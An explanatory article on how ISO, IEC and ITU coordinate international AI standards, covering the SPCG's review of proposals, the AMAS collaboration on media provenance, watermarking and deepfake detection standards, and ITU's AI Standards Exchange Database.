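# World Standards Cooperation: how ISO, IEC and ITU coordinate AI standards

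## How ISO, IEC and ITU coordinate their standards work, from 2001

World Standards Cooperation (WSC) is a partnership between three bodies that write international standards: ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) and ITU (the International Telecommunication Union). They set it up in 2001 to promote international standards and avoid duplicating work. Since 2024 much of its activity has concerned AI. The WSC leads a collaboration on media authenticity, ITU runs a public database of AI standards under the partnership, and the three bodies issued a joint statement on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025. Each body also learns what the other two are planning through an older, less visible routine.

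An international standard is a technical document that an international body has agreed on by consensus. It may specify a file format, a test method or how a company should manage a risk. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, though a standard that enough manufacturers adopt can be hard to avoid in practice.

### Three bodies with different members

International standards work is split among three bodies largely because the technologies arrived at different times. ITU was founded in 1865 to coordinate telegraphy, and IEC in 1906 as electric power spread. ISO, founded in 1947, took on nearly everything else.

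ISO, IEC and ITU differ in membership as well as subject. ISO and IEC are private associations with one member per country, a national body such as DIN, which represents Germany in ISO. The national bodies send experts to the committees and vote on the committees' drafts. ITU is a United Nations agency, so its members are governments, though companies also take part. ITU-T, the part of ITU that makes technical standards, calls them Recommendations. An advisory group, TSAG, steers ITU-T's work between assemblies held every four years.

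ISO and IEC dealt with their overlap in information technology by sharing a committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. According to its *Strategic Business Plan* (2025), 47 national bodies participate and another 58 observe. Its subcommittee SC 42 writes the general AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its development and use of AI. ITU-T is a liaison, so it can contribute to JTC 1's work but not vote. The awkward boundary in AI is therefore between ITU and the other two organisations.

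ITU-T has no single AI committee equivalent to SC 42. Its study groups are organised by area of telecommunications, and AI comes up in most of them. In 2022, the three bodies' coordination group identified three main groups working on general AI: SC 42, ITU-T's Study Group 13 on networks and its Study Group 16 on multimedia (whose work has since passed to Study Group 21). ITU's *Report on SPCG’s activities* (2022) listed another 21 groups across the three organisations that do specialised or preparatory work.

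This kind of overlap can easily arise unintentionally. A study group that writes about AI in networks needs terms, data requirements and ways of handling risk, and SC 42 covers all of these for AI in general. The same can happen in security. In January 2026 a TSAG working party proposed a new topic on AI security for Study Group 17, ITU-T's security group, according to ITU's *Draft report of the meeting of WP2/TSAG* (2026). JTC 1 has its own subcommittee on information security, SC 27.

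Two groups working on the same subject can still avoid producing rival documents. SC 27 and Study Group 17 already write some standards as a common text that both organisations publish, and a framework for checking the age of internet users was being developed this way in January 2026. JTC 1 and ITU-T have also worked together for years on video coding, including the MPEG-4 standard.

### What the WSC can and cannot do

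The WSC's stated aims are to strengthen the consensus-based standards systems of its three founders, promote the use of their standards and resolve outstanding issues about cooperation in their technical work. ITU's *World Standards Cooperation* page says the three will avoid duplication "as much as possible". At an ITU event on AI governance, ISO's Secretary-General, Sergio Mujica, gave the reason for this cooperation. "People don't care whether it is an ITU, IEC, or ISO standard," he said in remarks published in ITU's *AI Governance Day*, adding that they want to know what it does about their problem.

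Leaders of the three organisations meet in the WSC, where they can agree a work programme and assign tasks. The programme they approved in March 2021 included a review of the lessons from a joint task force on smart cities and an analysis of one other subject common to all three. The WSC doesn't publish standards. Each organisation's technical board still decides whether to open a new committee, and the organisations approve the texts.

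ISO, IEC and ITU have bound themselves to common rules on some procedural matters, but they have no comparable rules for deciding which of them writes which standard. In 2007 they adopted a single patent policy for cases where a company holds a patent on something that a draft standard would require everyone to use. The policy encourages participants to disclose such patents early. The three bodies also have joint guidelines and a shared declaration form, and each keeps an online patent database, as the US standards institute ANSI explains. An engineer who works in all three therefore has one set of patent rules to follow.

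### How a proposal goes through the coordination group

That question goes to the Standardization Programme Coordination Group (SPCG). ISO's Technical Management Board, IEC's Standardization Management Board and ITU-T's TSAG created the group under a 2018 resolution.

The SPCG examines proposals for new fields of work. These include new ISO or IEC committees, new ITU-T focus groups (temporary groups that prepare the ground for standards) and new "Questions", ITU-T's word for the topics it assigns to a study group. The terms of reference that ITU makes available set out the sequence:

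1. Someone proposes a new field to one of the three organisations. If another of them might be interested, staff inform the SPCG's chair and secretary as soon as the proposal comes in.
2. All SPCG members receive the information and indicate whether the subject concerns more than one organisation and needs coordination or joint work.
3. If they broadly agree that it does, the group writes a recommendation. It may suggest a coordination group of committee leaders, a joint working group to write standards together, or a committee that spans two or more of the organisations. The terms allow two weeks for this.
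4. The proposal meanwhile continues through voting or comment in its home organisation. The advice has to arrive before the board concerned makes its final decision.
5. The board decides, and tells the SPCG what it decided.

A footnote in the terms specifies that "recommendation" has its dictionary meaning, evidently because the group includes ITU-T, which calls its finished standards Recommendations.

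The SPCG does not normally review new standards that existing committees start within their own fields, so much of the work falls outside the procedure. JTC 1 alone had more than 500 standards in development in late 2025. The arrangement for individual projects is lighter. In February, ISO (2026) circulated a notice that lists the newly proposed work items of all three organisations and gives an address for questions.

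Each board may appoint up to five members for two-year terms, and the secretaries of the three boards sit permanently. In 2025 ITU-T's five representatives gave contact addresses at Apple, NEC, Ericsson, Orange and ZTE, which illustrates how large a part companies play in a body of governments. The chair also serves two years, and the terms of reference require the next chair to come from a different organisation.

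In practice, the chair has rotated less strictly than that. The first chair, from ISO's delegation, stayed for an exceptional second term. In 2021 the chair of ITU-T's Study Group 20 complained that at this pace ITU might wait eight years for its turn. The SPCG's leadership answered that there was no fixed order and that ITU could take the next term. That term went to IEC instead. Thomas Korssell of IEC's board held the chair by November 2024, and the members re-elected him for another two years.

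### The record up to January 2025

The SPCG's annual report, which ITU (2025) put before TSAG, counts 79 proposals reviewed by January 2025. Set beside the figures from January 2022, the totals look like this:

| | January 2022 | January 2025 | Added in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 39 | 79 | 40 |
| Of interest to more than one body | 22 | 53 | 31 |
| Recommendations | 9 | 39 | 30 |
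| Recommendations taken up | not given | 22 | not known |

More than one organisation was interested in 67% of the proposals, so the concern about overlap is well founded. The SPCG wrote a recommendation for about half of the proposals it reviewed, or 74% of those with shared interest. Up to 2022 it made a recommendation in fewer than half of the cases of shared interest, but over the next three years the number of recommendations nearly equalled the number of such cases.

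Boards took up 22 of the 39 recommendations, or 56%. The annual report calls this number low and explains that some proposals go on hold or become part of existing structures. A board cannot follow advice about a committee it never creates, so 56% is not an acceptance rate. The other 17 recommendations include advice on proposals that lapsed and perhaps advice that a board turned down. The report does not give the split between them, which would be the best single measure of the SPCG's influence.

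ITU-T's representatives filed their next report in January 2026. ITU's *Agenda, document allocation and work plan* (2026) for that month's TSAG meeting lists the report for delegates to note.

### AI-native networks, and a letter to 28 addressees

Eleven of the 79 proposals came in after the group's June 2024 report. Eight were from ISO, on subjects from express delivery to yoga, and one was from IEC. The other two were from ITU-T, both on AI. The response to one, on watermarking and the authenticity of media, was a wider collaboration called AMAS. The other went through the usual process.

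This was a proposal for work on "artificial intelligence native" telecommunication networks, which are designed with AI built in rather than added later. The SPCG found relevant work in both ISO and IEC. It pointed to SC 42, which covers AI in general, and SC 6, the JTC 1 subcommittee on telecommunications and the exchange of information between systems.

The annual report lists the two subcommittees as collaborations "to be considered by proposer". The SPCG told the people starting the work whom they ought to talk to, but it did not divide the subject among the three groups or ask ITU-T to wait. The report does not record whether those conversations took place.

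An invitation that an ITU-T focus group on embodied AI approved on 7 May 2026 gives some idea of how such contact happens. Embodied AI is AI that acts through a physical body, such as a robot, and the group was inviting others to take part in its meetings. ITU's record lists 28 addressees. Thirteen are ISO, IEC or joint committees and groups, including SC 42, SC 6 and ISO's committees on robotics and health informatics. Most of the rest are ITU-T's own study groups, and the SPCG is also on the list. The invitation went to every group with a plausible interest, but each recipient still has to judge whether its own plans conflict with the focus group's, and a busy committee may well file the invitation without checking.

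### Maps of existing work

The SPCG keeps two inventories, called landscapes, of work already under way. The general landscape lists subjects on which more than one of the organisations is active, with the relevant committees for each; in 2022 it covered 60 subjects. The AI landscape lists individual standards. It grew out of a pilot project that began with AI because the people the SPCG consulted had put that subject first. In 2022 the SPCG planned to show the AI landscape to the leaders of SC 42 and Study Groups 13 and 16, then hold a round table with them to find out where they needed to coordinate.

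Both maps began as tables. By early 2025 the SPCG was turning them into interactive tools, and ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 82* (2026) announced in March that the general map was available in that form. Someone with an idea for a new standard can look up a subject and see which committees already work on it, who might be a partner and where the risk of duplication is high. ISO "strongly advised" proposers to do this before they submit anything. The map is useful because people can consult it before they have a proposal to defend, whereas the SPCG's review starts only once a proposal exists.

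### Whether advice is enough

The SPCG and the WSC can only make recommendations, so they cannot stop ITU-T and SC 42 from both writing a standard on the same aspect of AI if each has members who support the work. In 2022, the SPCG's leadership described the group as a consultative body with no responsibility for decisions.

That remark was prompted by a list of grievances that the chair of Study Group 20 had sent to TSAG. He wrote that the recommendations lacked background on ITU's activities, that nobody had shared the map of existing work with the study groups, and that most of the views came from IEC and ISO. He also asked on what legal basis the smart cities task force should consult the SPCG before it went to the boards. The leadership replied that there was none and that the group was only offering advice. Its ITU-T members promised to consult the study groups much more. If advice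 alone provoked these complaints, a veto would probably have driven some participants out, which helps to explain why the group has no more power than it does.

There is also a principled case for leaving decisions where they are. Neither the governments in ITU nor the national standards bodies in ISO and IEC have agreed to let the other group decide what their organisations may work on. ITU-T also has no central body to settle disputes among its own groups. In January 2026 the TSAG working party concluded that a "lead" study group coordinates the others "without authoritative power" over them. It then failed to agree on making Study Group 17 the lead on trust, after Study Group 20 raised concerns. Since ITU-T will not give one of its own study groups authority over the rest, it is unlikely to give that authority to a committee it shares with ISO and IEC.

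The SPCG's advice can become an instruction when a board adopts it. In January 2026 the ISO and IEC boards set up a joint committee on digital product passports, which are electronic records of what a product contains and where it came from. In the decision, recorded in ISO's *Resolutions adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026), the boards stressed the need for liaisons with ITU-T study groups "as recommended by the SPCG" and told the new committee to report back in June on its dealings with existing groups.

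So the objection holds for deliberate competition, which the SPCG has no means to stop. It is weaker for accidental duplication, which people can avoid by finding out about each other early. The three bodies could ask for more here without taking a decision away from anyone. The communiqué that advises ISO's proposers to consult the map also says that, from October 2026, they must state on the proposal form how they will consider the relevance of gender to their subject. ISO could make a check for existing work compulsory in the same way.

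## Standards for showing whether media is authentic, 2024 to 2026

On 31 May 2024, during its annual AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, ITU held a workshop on ways of marking AI content and on deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered media that convincingly imitate real people or events. The main result was a decision to start a standards collaboration under the WSC, with ITU as convener. This became the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS). It was also the response to the watermarking proposal that the SPCG reviewed.

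Alessandra Sala, who directs AI and data science at the image library Shutterstock, chairs AMAS. In 2025 the participants included ISO, IEC, ITU, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the companies DataTrails and Deep Media, the human rights organisation WITNESS, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with more than 300 members. Participation is open to standards bodies, governments, companies and "other relevant organizations", according to the workshop report, ITU's *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI*. The only requirement for joining listed on ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* page is a free ITU account, which gives access to the documents. The page also offers a mailing list.

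AMAS has three pillars. The technical pillar maps existing standards and looks for gaps. The policy pillar, which ISO leads, connects governments with standards bodies, and the communications pillar, under IEC, publicises the work. Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe and Touradj Ebrahimi, a professor in Lausanne who convenes the JPEG committee, lead the technical pillar. Both have expertise and a stake in the field, since Adobe sits on C2PA's steering committee and the JPEG committee is writing its own family of standards, JPEG Trust.

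The first two papers came out at the following year's summit, on 11 July 2025, according to a press release carried by EEJournal (2025). One maps technical standards and the other advises policymakers. A disclaimer in both says that the secretariats of ISO, IEC and ITU prepared them, that the views are the authors' own, and that the papers are neither standards nor positions that the three bodies' members have formally approved. They therefore offer governments informed advice, without the consensus behind an international standard.

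### Provenance records, watermarks and detection

C2PA's standard for provenance, called Content Credentials, attaches a signed record to a file. A camera or editing program notes the file's history, such as when someone took the picture and which tools changed it. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file does, and signs the whole record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. Software can add the record when it exports a file, and some hardware can add it when it creates the file (Buttle and Parokkil, 2025, *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards*).

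The viewer still needs a reason to trust the key. H.MMAUTH, an ITU-T draft on authenticating video, has the viewer obtain the public key from an independent source, such as a trust centre, instead of from the video itself. Even then, the signature only shows who vouches for the record, and a dishonest signer can sign a false one. A missing record does not show whether a picture is authentic, because many authentic pictures never had one.

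A watermark is a signal placed in the media itself, usually too faint for people to notice. Software that knows the pattern can find it even when the file has lost its attached record. Watermarks can survive compression or cropping, but heavy editing may destroy them. They hold little information, often just an identifier or a sign that a particular AI tool made the content.

Detection programs examine a picture or sound for traces of generation or manipulation and estimate how likely it is that either occurred. They don't need the maker's cooperation, so detection is the only one of the three methods that can work on a fake whose maker avoided every marking scheme. However, makers of fakes can adapt to detection, and Buttle and Parokkil describe a "back and forth war" between the two sides. A high score is also harder to check than a signature, because its reliability depends on how well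 the detector works on that type of media.

The methods can support each other. In "Durable" Content Credentials, the publisher adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint, a compact description of what the picture looks like. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint can still match after small changes to the picture. If the signed record goes missing, either the watermark or the fingerprint can lead back to a stored copy of it.

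### What the technical paper maps

The technical paper is also available with a Japanese translation, as the Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*. It has 34 entries, sorted into five clusters:

| Cluster | What the specifications do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content provenance | Record a file's origin and history | C2PA's Content Credentials |
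| Trust and authenticity | Help people judge whether content is genuine | JPEG Trust |
| Asset identifiers | Give an item of content a unique code | ISO 24138, the International Standard Content Code |
| Rights declarations | State how others may use content, including for AI training | robots.txt, which tells web crawlers what to leave alone |
| Watermarking | Mark the content itself, or test such marks | IEEE P3361, a draft on testing how robust watermarks are |

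ITU's own summary in *AI Standards for Global Impact* differs slightly, counting "over 35" standards in six categories but naming only five of the categories. The sixth is probably the "Other" column in the paper's table, which has three entries that fit none of the clusters. Content Credentials appears twice in the list, as C2PA's specification and as ISO 22144, the draft that would make it an international standard.

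Twenty-two of the entries had been published by July 2025, one of them only as a temporary document, and 12 were still in preparation. Committees of ISO, IEC or ITU are responsible for 14, and the other 20 come from bodies such as the web consortium W3C, the engineering association IEEE and industry groups. Coordination among the three WSC partners alone would therefore cover less than half of the list, which is a good argument for an open collaboration like AMAS.

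A second table sorts the specifications by type of media. About a third apply to any medium. Seven are specific to video but only three to audio, even though Buttle and Parokkil list voice cloning among the threats. Detection has even less coverage. It was part of AMAS's remit from the start, but it has no cluster, and the only entry devoted to judging detection services is H.VADS, an ITU-T draft that applies to video.

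Readers have to work out these gaps from the tables. Tech.eu's report on the launch, *Geneva sets standards for trust in the age of AI* (2025), credited the paper with identifying gaps, but the paper does not list them separately. The conclusion recommends harmonising overlapping standards but does not name any. It also suggests work on new watermarks for synthetic media and on decentralised technology for provenance, along with education and pilot projects to encourage adoption.

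The descriptions are too general to help an engineer choose between two specifications. Eight of them end with the same sentence, about content being easy to identify and retrieve. One of the eight describes a 2012 review article on watermarking medical images, which isn't a standard. The paper is more useful as a directory, since most entries link to the specification and give its status.

### A news photograph, from camera to reader

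Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, and an editor uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post. The camera supports Content Credentials, so it signs a record when the photographer takes the picture. The editing program adds an entry about the AI edit and signs again. The newsroom can add its name and a credit using two of the metadata standards on AMAS's list, CAWG Metadata and the IPTC Photo Metadata Standard. Before publication, the newsroom embeds a watermark in the image and stores a fingerprint of it.

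So far, showing whether media is authentic has relied almost entirely on provenance standards, and they have worked well. Anyone who opens the published file in suitable software can see that the picture came from a camera, that someone altered it with AI and which organisation vouches for it.

The newsroom then posts the photograph on a social media platform, which makes a smaller copy and strips the metadata, including the signed record. Leaving the record attached would not have been enough, because the hash no longer matches the resized picture. To keep the chain intact, the platform would also have to add an entry for its own change and sign it. Standards can specify how to do this, but they are voluntary, and the platform may have no commercial reason to follow them.

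A reader who comes across the copy sees a flooded street and no label. If the watermark has survived, software that recognises it can look up the stored record. Software can also find the record from the fingerprint, and might be able to do so from an identifier such as the International Standard Content Code, which software calculates from the content. All of these methods need a maintained database and an app that checks it automatically. JPEG Trust would then let the reader or the app decide which evidence is sufficient for a given purpose.

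Without any of that, the reader has only a detection tool, and this photograph is hard to classify because it is real apart from a patch at the edge. A verdict of "AI-generated" would mislead the reader about the flood, and a verdict of "authentic" would leave out the edit.

None of the three methods can fully solve the problem of malinformation, which is Buttle and Parokkil's term for factual material used out of context to cause harm. For example, someone could repost the same photograph next year as evidence of a different flood. The picture would pass every test of authenticity. The date in its signed record could show that it was taken before that flood, but only if the record survived the upload and the reader looked at it.

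### What the policy paper advises

Carol Buttle, who advises governments on technology, and Cindy Parokkil, ISO's lead on AI policy, wrote the second paper for policymakers and regulators. ITU's summit report credits it with drawing on regulation and practice in 60 countries. It sets aside asset identifiers and rights declarations as less relevant to false information and arranges government action in three stages, a scheme familiar from cybersecurity:

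- **Prevention** covers labels, watermarks and provenance tools, as well as risk assessments and public education.
- **Detection** means using technology to find manipulated content, with safeguards for any personal data that the tools process.
- **Response** includes penalties, ways for people to dispute decisions about content, and blocking sites that repeatedly host infringing material.

The scheme lists blocking an entire site alongside a complaints procedure, although blocking is a drastic measure. The paper tells policymakers to protect freedom of expression and notes that Singapore's law on online falsehoods has drawn criticism for its possible effect on speech. But the scheme gives little guidance on when a block would be proportionate.

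The paper mainly advises governments to refer to international standards in their rules instead of each writing its own technical requirements. According to the paper, this gives countries a common vocabulary, avoids tying them to one company's technology, and lets technical rules change without a new law. A regulator would first choose what to regulate, whether to make the rules voluntary or mandatory, and how much effort to require. The paper includes a matrix for these choices, and checklists for regulators and technology companies.

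ISO writes such standards and so has an interest in this advice, but the argument is reasonable. Its model is ISO 14971, a standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which authorities in the United States, Europe and Japan have all adopted. However, a regulator can keep a medical device off the market until its maker shows that it complies, while nobody can inspect each photograph before it circulates. The nearest equivalent would be to test the camera, the editing program or the platform.

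The paper partly addresses this in its discussion of conformity assessment, the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether something meets a standard. It describes the assessments that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but leaves open whether generative AI and media authentication need a similar approach. It recommends the World Trade Organization's guidelines for choosing a suitable type of assessment. This discussion is the part of the paper most relevant to the break in the photograph's provenance record, because a certified platform would have to show that it keeps such records intact.

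Buttle and Parokkil also note that their mapping of standards overlapped with the technical paper's, which they take as a sign of strong consensus across fields. The overlap is weak evidence of such consensus, because both exercises took place within AMAS and many of the same people probably supplied suggestions for both.

### The two papers of July 2026

At the 2026 summit, AMAS also released a survey of generative AI law by region and an updated edition of the technical paper. Sala wrote in her announcement, *Building trust in AI-generated media*, that the survey shows where governments' approaches "are beginning to converge" and that the updated paper gives a stronger basis for making different systems work together. Her post doesn't list the standards added to or removed from the map between editions.

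The legal survey expands on the 2025 policy paper's brief review of laws in Europe, Africa, the Asia-Pacific region and the Americas. Most of those laws concern online safety, privacy or cybercrime in general, and only two of those the paper describes explicitly require companies to mark AI content. China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" require platforms to label it, and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI tools to tag what their systems generate. Buttle and Parokkil noted that the Act does not expressly class deceptive deepfakes as high-risk. They found no comprehensive federal law on misinformation in the United States, which they attributed to the First Amendment.

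A student project under AMAS is building a tool on the same subject. *From deepfakes to digital trust*, by AMAS chair Sala, describes an interactive map that colours each jurisdiction according to whether its rules are in force, in draft, voluntary or absent. Users can click on a country to see which rules would apply to AI content there. The students also plan a "compliance passport", a machine-readable record built on C2PA's standard that would travel with the content across borders. A platform that strips the flood photograph's record would also strip the passport.

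### Whether platforms use the standards

The technical paper gives the publisher and status of each specification but not who has implemented it, so it does not show whether mapping leads to adoption. The list of companies involved does not show this either. Google and Meta sit on C2PA's steering committee, and ITU's programme for AMAS's July 2025 workshop includes a speaker from TikTok. These companies clearly know about the standards already and would learn little from a better map.

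How their services treat a signed file is what matters. A fair test would be to upload signed pictures and videos to each large platform, then check whether the provenance data is still in the copy that other users download and whether those users see a label. A platform might do only one of these. It might read the provenance data on upload, show a label and then discard the data, which would leave the next platform with nothing to read. Another might keep the data in the file, where hardly anyone will look, without showing a label. Repeating the test after each edition of AMAS's papers would show whether practice was changing, though not whether AMAS had caused the change.

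Pressure on companies is more likely to come from law than from a map of standards. At the 2025 summit, ITU urged companies to use advanced tools to detect and remove deepfakes, as reported in Reuters' *UN report urges stronger measures to detect AI-driven deepfakes*, but it cannot make them do so. The EU has more leverage. In March 2026 the European Commission published a second draft of a voluntary code to help companies meet the AI Act's transparency rules. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), the draft promotes open standards for marking AI content and envisages a common EU icon. A company that needs to show compliance would then have a practical reason to pick a standard from the map. However, the code is for companies that provide or deploy AI systems, so it helps more when someone creates or edits a picture than after the picture is uploaded.

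AMAS says technical tools will not be enough. Sala argues that detection and regulation need support from platforms, rights protection and public understanding, and that deepfake laws should treat media literacy as a "formal cornerstone". She adds that literacy protects free expression better than relying only on enforcement and takedowns. One of the student projects teaches people to stop, check the source, examine the content, see whether other information agrees, and reflect before acting. This routine would help with the recycled flood photograph, a genuine picture with a false caption, but would be much less useful for spotting the missing lamp post.

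Another student project, AMITO, lets people check a suspicious image or video by forwarding it on WhatsApp or Telegram, without having to find and learn a specialist tool. It examines provenance signals, metadata, signs of manipulation and publicly available evidence, then explains in plain language what it found and how uncertain the result is. This suits a partly edited photograph better than a verdict of real or fake. AMITO can only examine the copy it receives, so if a platform has already removed the signed record, it has to rely on a surviving watermark, a match elsewhere or detection.

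## The UN's call for an AI standards exchange and the database that followed, 2024 to 2026

On 29 May 2024, two days before the workshop that led to AMAS, the heads of IEC and ISO and ITU's standards director, Seizo Onoe, made a joint commitment at the AI for Good Global Summit. The moderator asked whether governments could rely on the WSC to coordinate AI standards, and the panel agreed that they could. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Harmonizing High-Tech* (2024) contains no timetable or new procedure. Sergio Mujica of ISO said that the three bodies only need to exchange information on some subjects. On others, he said, they might make their standards work together or recognise each other's, and where appropriate they could write one standard with all three logos.

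Mujica also admitted that the field was crowded and that many governments and companies were confused about which standards to use. Four months later, a UN advisory body proposed an AI standards exchange to address the problem.

### What the UN body proposed

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report counted 117 AI standards from ITU, ISO, IEC and the engineering association IEEE by mid-2024, up from three in 2018. The number depends heavily on what qualifies as an AI standard; Onoe had said in May that ITU alone had published more than 100.

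The advisory body was more worried about what the standards meant than how many there were. Committees had written most of them to answer specific questions, and common terms such as fairness, safety and transparency had no agreed definition or measure. Few agreed standards dealt with AI's energy use. There was also no worldwide mechanism for all standards bodies to coordinate, and the SPCG covers only three of them.

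The third recommendation was therefore an "AI standards exchange". National and international standards bodies would take part, along with technology companies, civil society and members of a new international scientific panel on AI. The exchange would have three tasks:

- keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems;
- debate and evaluate the standards, and the processes for creating them;
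- identify where new standards are needed.

The advisory body described a "clearing house" that would work with existing efforts such as the UK's AI Standards Hub. It did not want the UN to write standards itself. It also suggested that ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE lead a summit on AI standards, with annual follow-ups. The UN human rights office, the International Labour Organization and others would help raise economic, ethical and human rights questions.

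### What governments and standards bodies agreed to

UN member states adopted much less specific language that month in the *Global Digital Compact*. They call on standards bodies to collaborate on interoperable AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights (paragraph 58). They also promise to promote AI systems that protect linguistic and cultural diversity (paragraph 59), and encourage partnerships to provide training and wider access to AI models, data and computing power (paragraph 60).

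None of these paragraphs mentions an exchange, a register or a database. ITU later wrote that all three had "proposed the establishment of an AI Standards Exchange", but that proposal came from the advisory body. Member states had asked for collaboration without specifying its form.

ITU's own members were also cautious. At their October 2024 assembly in New Delhi, they adopted *Resolution 101*, in which they told the study groups to continue applying AI to telecommunications and to review their AI Recommendations periodically. They also asked ITU's standards director to share information among members about ITU-T's AI work and to look for opportunities to cooperate with others "as appropriate". The resolution repeatedly refers to AI "in relation to telecommunications", and it doesn't mention a database either.

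The clearest request for a database came from the Global Standards Symposium, held in New Delhi on 14 October, just before the assembly. According to ITU's *The 5th Global Standards Symposium*, participants invited ITU to work with other bodies on a repository of standards for AI systems and methods of evaluating them. They also invited ITU, IEC and ISO to hold an annual AI standards summit.

On the same day, World Standards Day, the three bodies announced a summit to be held in Seoul in December 2025. ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024) describes the summit as a direct response to the UN's call. It would be the second in the series, after one taking place in New Delhi that week. On 18 October, ITU (2024) announced that the three were also developing the database together and called it a key priority for the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

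The SPCG prepared a separate reply to the advisory body's recommendation, highlighting the collaboration that already existed, and left the WSC to decide whether to send it to the UN. ITU reported to TSAG that the WSC received the reply well and put it on the agenda for its meeting of 28 November 2024. It is unclear from that report whether the UN ever received it. The reply was fair about ISO, IEC and ITU, which did have a working procedure, but it was a weaker answer to the advisory body's main complaint, which concerned every standards organisation.

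### How the database works

The AI Standards Exchange Database went live on 11 July 2025, during that year's AI for Good summit. ITU had organised a standards day with ISO and IEC called the "International AI Standards Exchange", with 13 supporting workshops over four days on subjects from farming to AI testing. The event and the database both took their names from the UN body's term. ITU runs the database under the WSC, in partnership with IEEE, the AI Standards Hub and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

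Each database entry describes one publication. ITU sorts the entries into international standards, national standards, technical reports, technical specifications, technical papers, guides and other publications. The database covers drafts as well as documents in force.

The database holds three groups of information about each publication. The first is general details, which include the title, abstract, date, status, publisher and responsible committee. The second describes how people would use the AI: the industry, the application, any use cases and the "human-AI activity" (the human activity that the system automates). The third is other details, which include whether the publication is open source.

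At the launch, Bilel Jamoussi of ITU showed how a search would work. He chose AI for health, pointed out the filters for international standards and human-AI activity, and selected IEEE as the publisher, which brought up three standards. He said a user could then click on a standard "and have access to it", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025).

That access may cost money. The database does not store the publications but links to pages where users can download the text or find out how to obtain it, for example by buying it. Jamoussi did not name the three health standards or say whether they were free. ITU-T offers its Recommendations free online, but ISO and IEC sell most of their standards. A small company could use the database to find out which standards it needs and still have to pay to read them.

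Standards bodies add their publications through an online form. ITU planned a coordination committee of the contributing bodies to oversee updates and decide which details each entry must include. Agreeing on what counts as an AI standard would be a good first job for the committee. Otherwise one body might submit everything that mentions machine learning while another submits only its general AI standards, and the totals would not be comparable.

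### From 700 entries to 870

The database opened with more than 700 entries from ISO, IEC, ITU, IEEE and IETF. By June 2026, less than a year later, it had more than 870, according to ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*. In *AI for Good 2026*, Onoe (2026) also listed ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, and TTA, its South Korean counterpart, as contributors.

Some of the increase may come from publications that ETSI and TTA already had, and the total includes drafts and technical reports, so these figures are not a count of new standards.

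The choice of contributors also leaves gaps. Both new contributors are telecommunications bodies, and telecommunications is ITU's own field. Neither the web consortium W3C nor C2PA is on Onoe's list. AMAS's map of media standards includes work by both, so it is still useful for finding provenance standards.

### What became of the UN body's proposal

The database covers only part of what the UN body had in mind, and other activities cover some of the rest:

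| What the UN body proposed | What the standards bodies set up |
|---|---|
| A register of standards for measuring and evaluating AI | A broader catalogue of AI standards, sorted by industry and use |
| A register of definitions | None among the database's listed components |
| Debate and evaluation of standards | Discussion at summits and workshops, but no listed field for assessments |
| Identification of gaps | Separate projects, such as AMAS's map for media |
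| Companies, civil society and scientists as participants | A planned committee of the contributing standards bodies |
| An annual summit | Summits in New Delhi in 2024 and Seoul in 2025 |

The catalogue covers more than the proposed register, which helps someone starting from an industry such as health or farming. It is less convenient for a regulator who wants to know how to test a system for bias, because ITU does not categorise standards by what they measure. The regulator would have to search by keyword and read the abstracts.

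Definitions are the more serious omission. Mujica said at the May 2024 panel that people use words such as "risk" and "advanced AI" to mean different things, and that agreeing on definitions would be a huge contribution. Agreement may take years, but a register could start by showing each body's definition of a term side by side. Committees could then see where the definitions differ before writing anything new.

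The change in participants also affects the debating task, because a committee of publishers has little reason to call a fellow member's standard poor, even though it has good reason to keep the entries accurate. Companies that have tried to apply a standard, or people affected by a system that complies with it, are better placed to criticize it. They can speak at a summit, but the planned committee has no seats for them.

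### Several lists of the same standards

The database had predecessors. The AI Standards Hub, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory, already ran a searchable database of AI standards. Paul Gaskell, a UK government official, said at the July 2025 launch that feedback from users showed it was raising awareness and understanding. The Hub's pages also invite people to comment on individual standards, which is closer to the debate the UN body wanted than anything ITU has described for its own database.

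StandICT.eu's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Standards* comes from another database. An EU-funded project built that database from the work of many standards bodies, and users can export their results. ITU-T's AI coordination group collects information on other organisations' standards for a roadmap, and the SPCG has its AI map.

The lists clearly overlap in places, even though the organisations cooperate to avoid duplication. The main problem is maintenance, because when a draft becomes a standard, someone has to update its status in every list. If two lists disagree, users won't know which is current.

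ITU has tried to limit the problem with the UK hub. Jamoussi said ITU had talked to the hub about using what already existed and combining the data in one portal. It would be sensible for ITU to maintain the basic facts about each standard and for the hub to add discussion and guidance.

The SPCG's separate AI map seems harder to justify, because all three organisations it covers contribute to the database, which includes more publishers and more detail. The SPCG could take its list of AI standards from the database and maintain only its general map of committees.

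### What a catalogue leaves undecided

A regulator who knows that 870 publications exist still has to work out which are good. At the launch, Gill said that governments and industry were often confused by the proliferation of standards. He was careful to say only that some might overlap and some might not be fit for purpose. He wanted standards bodies to meet regularly to discuss how people were applying the standards, take in their feedback and reduce overlap. He also said that the usual development cycle, which a database cannot shorten, was too slow for AI.

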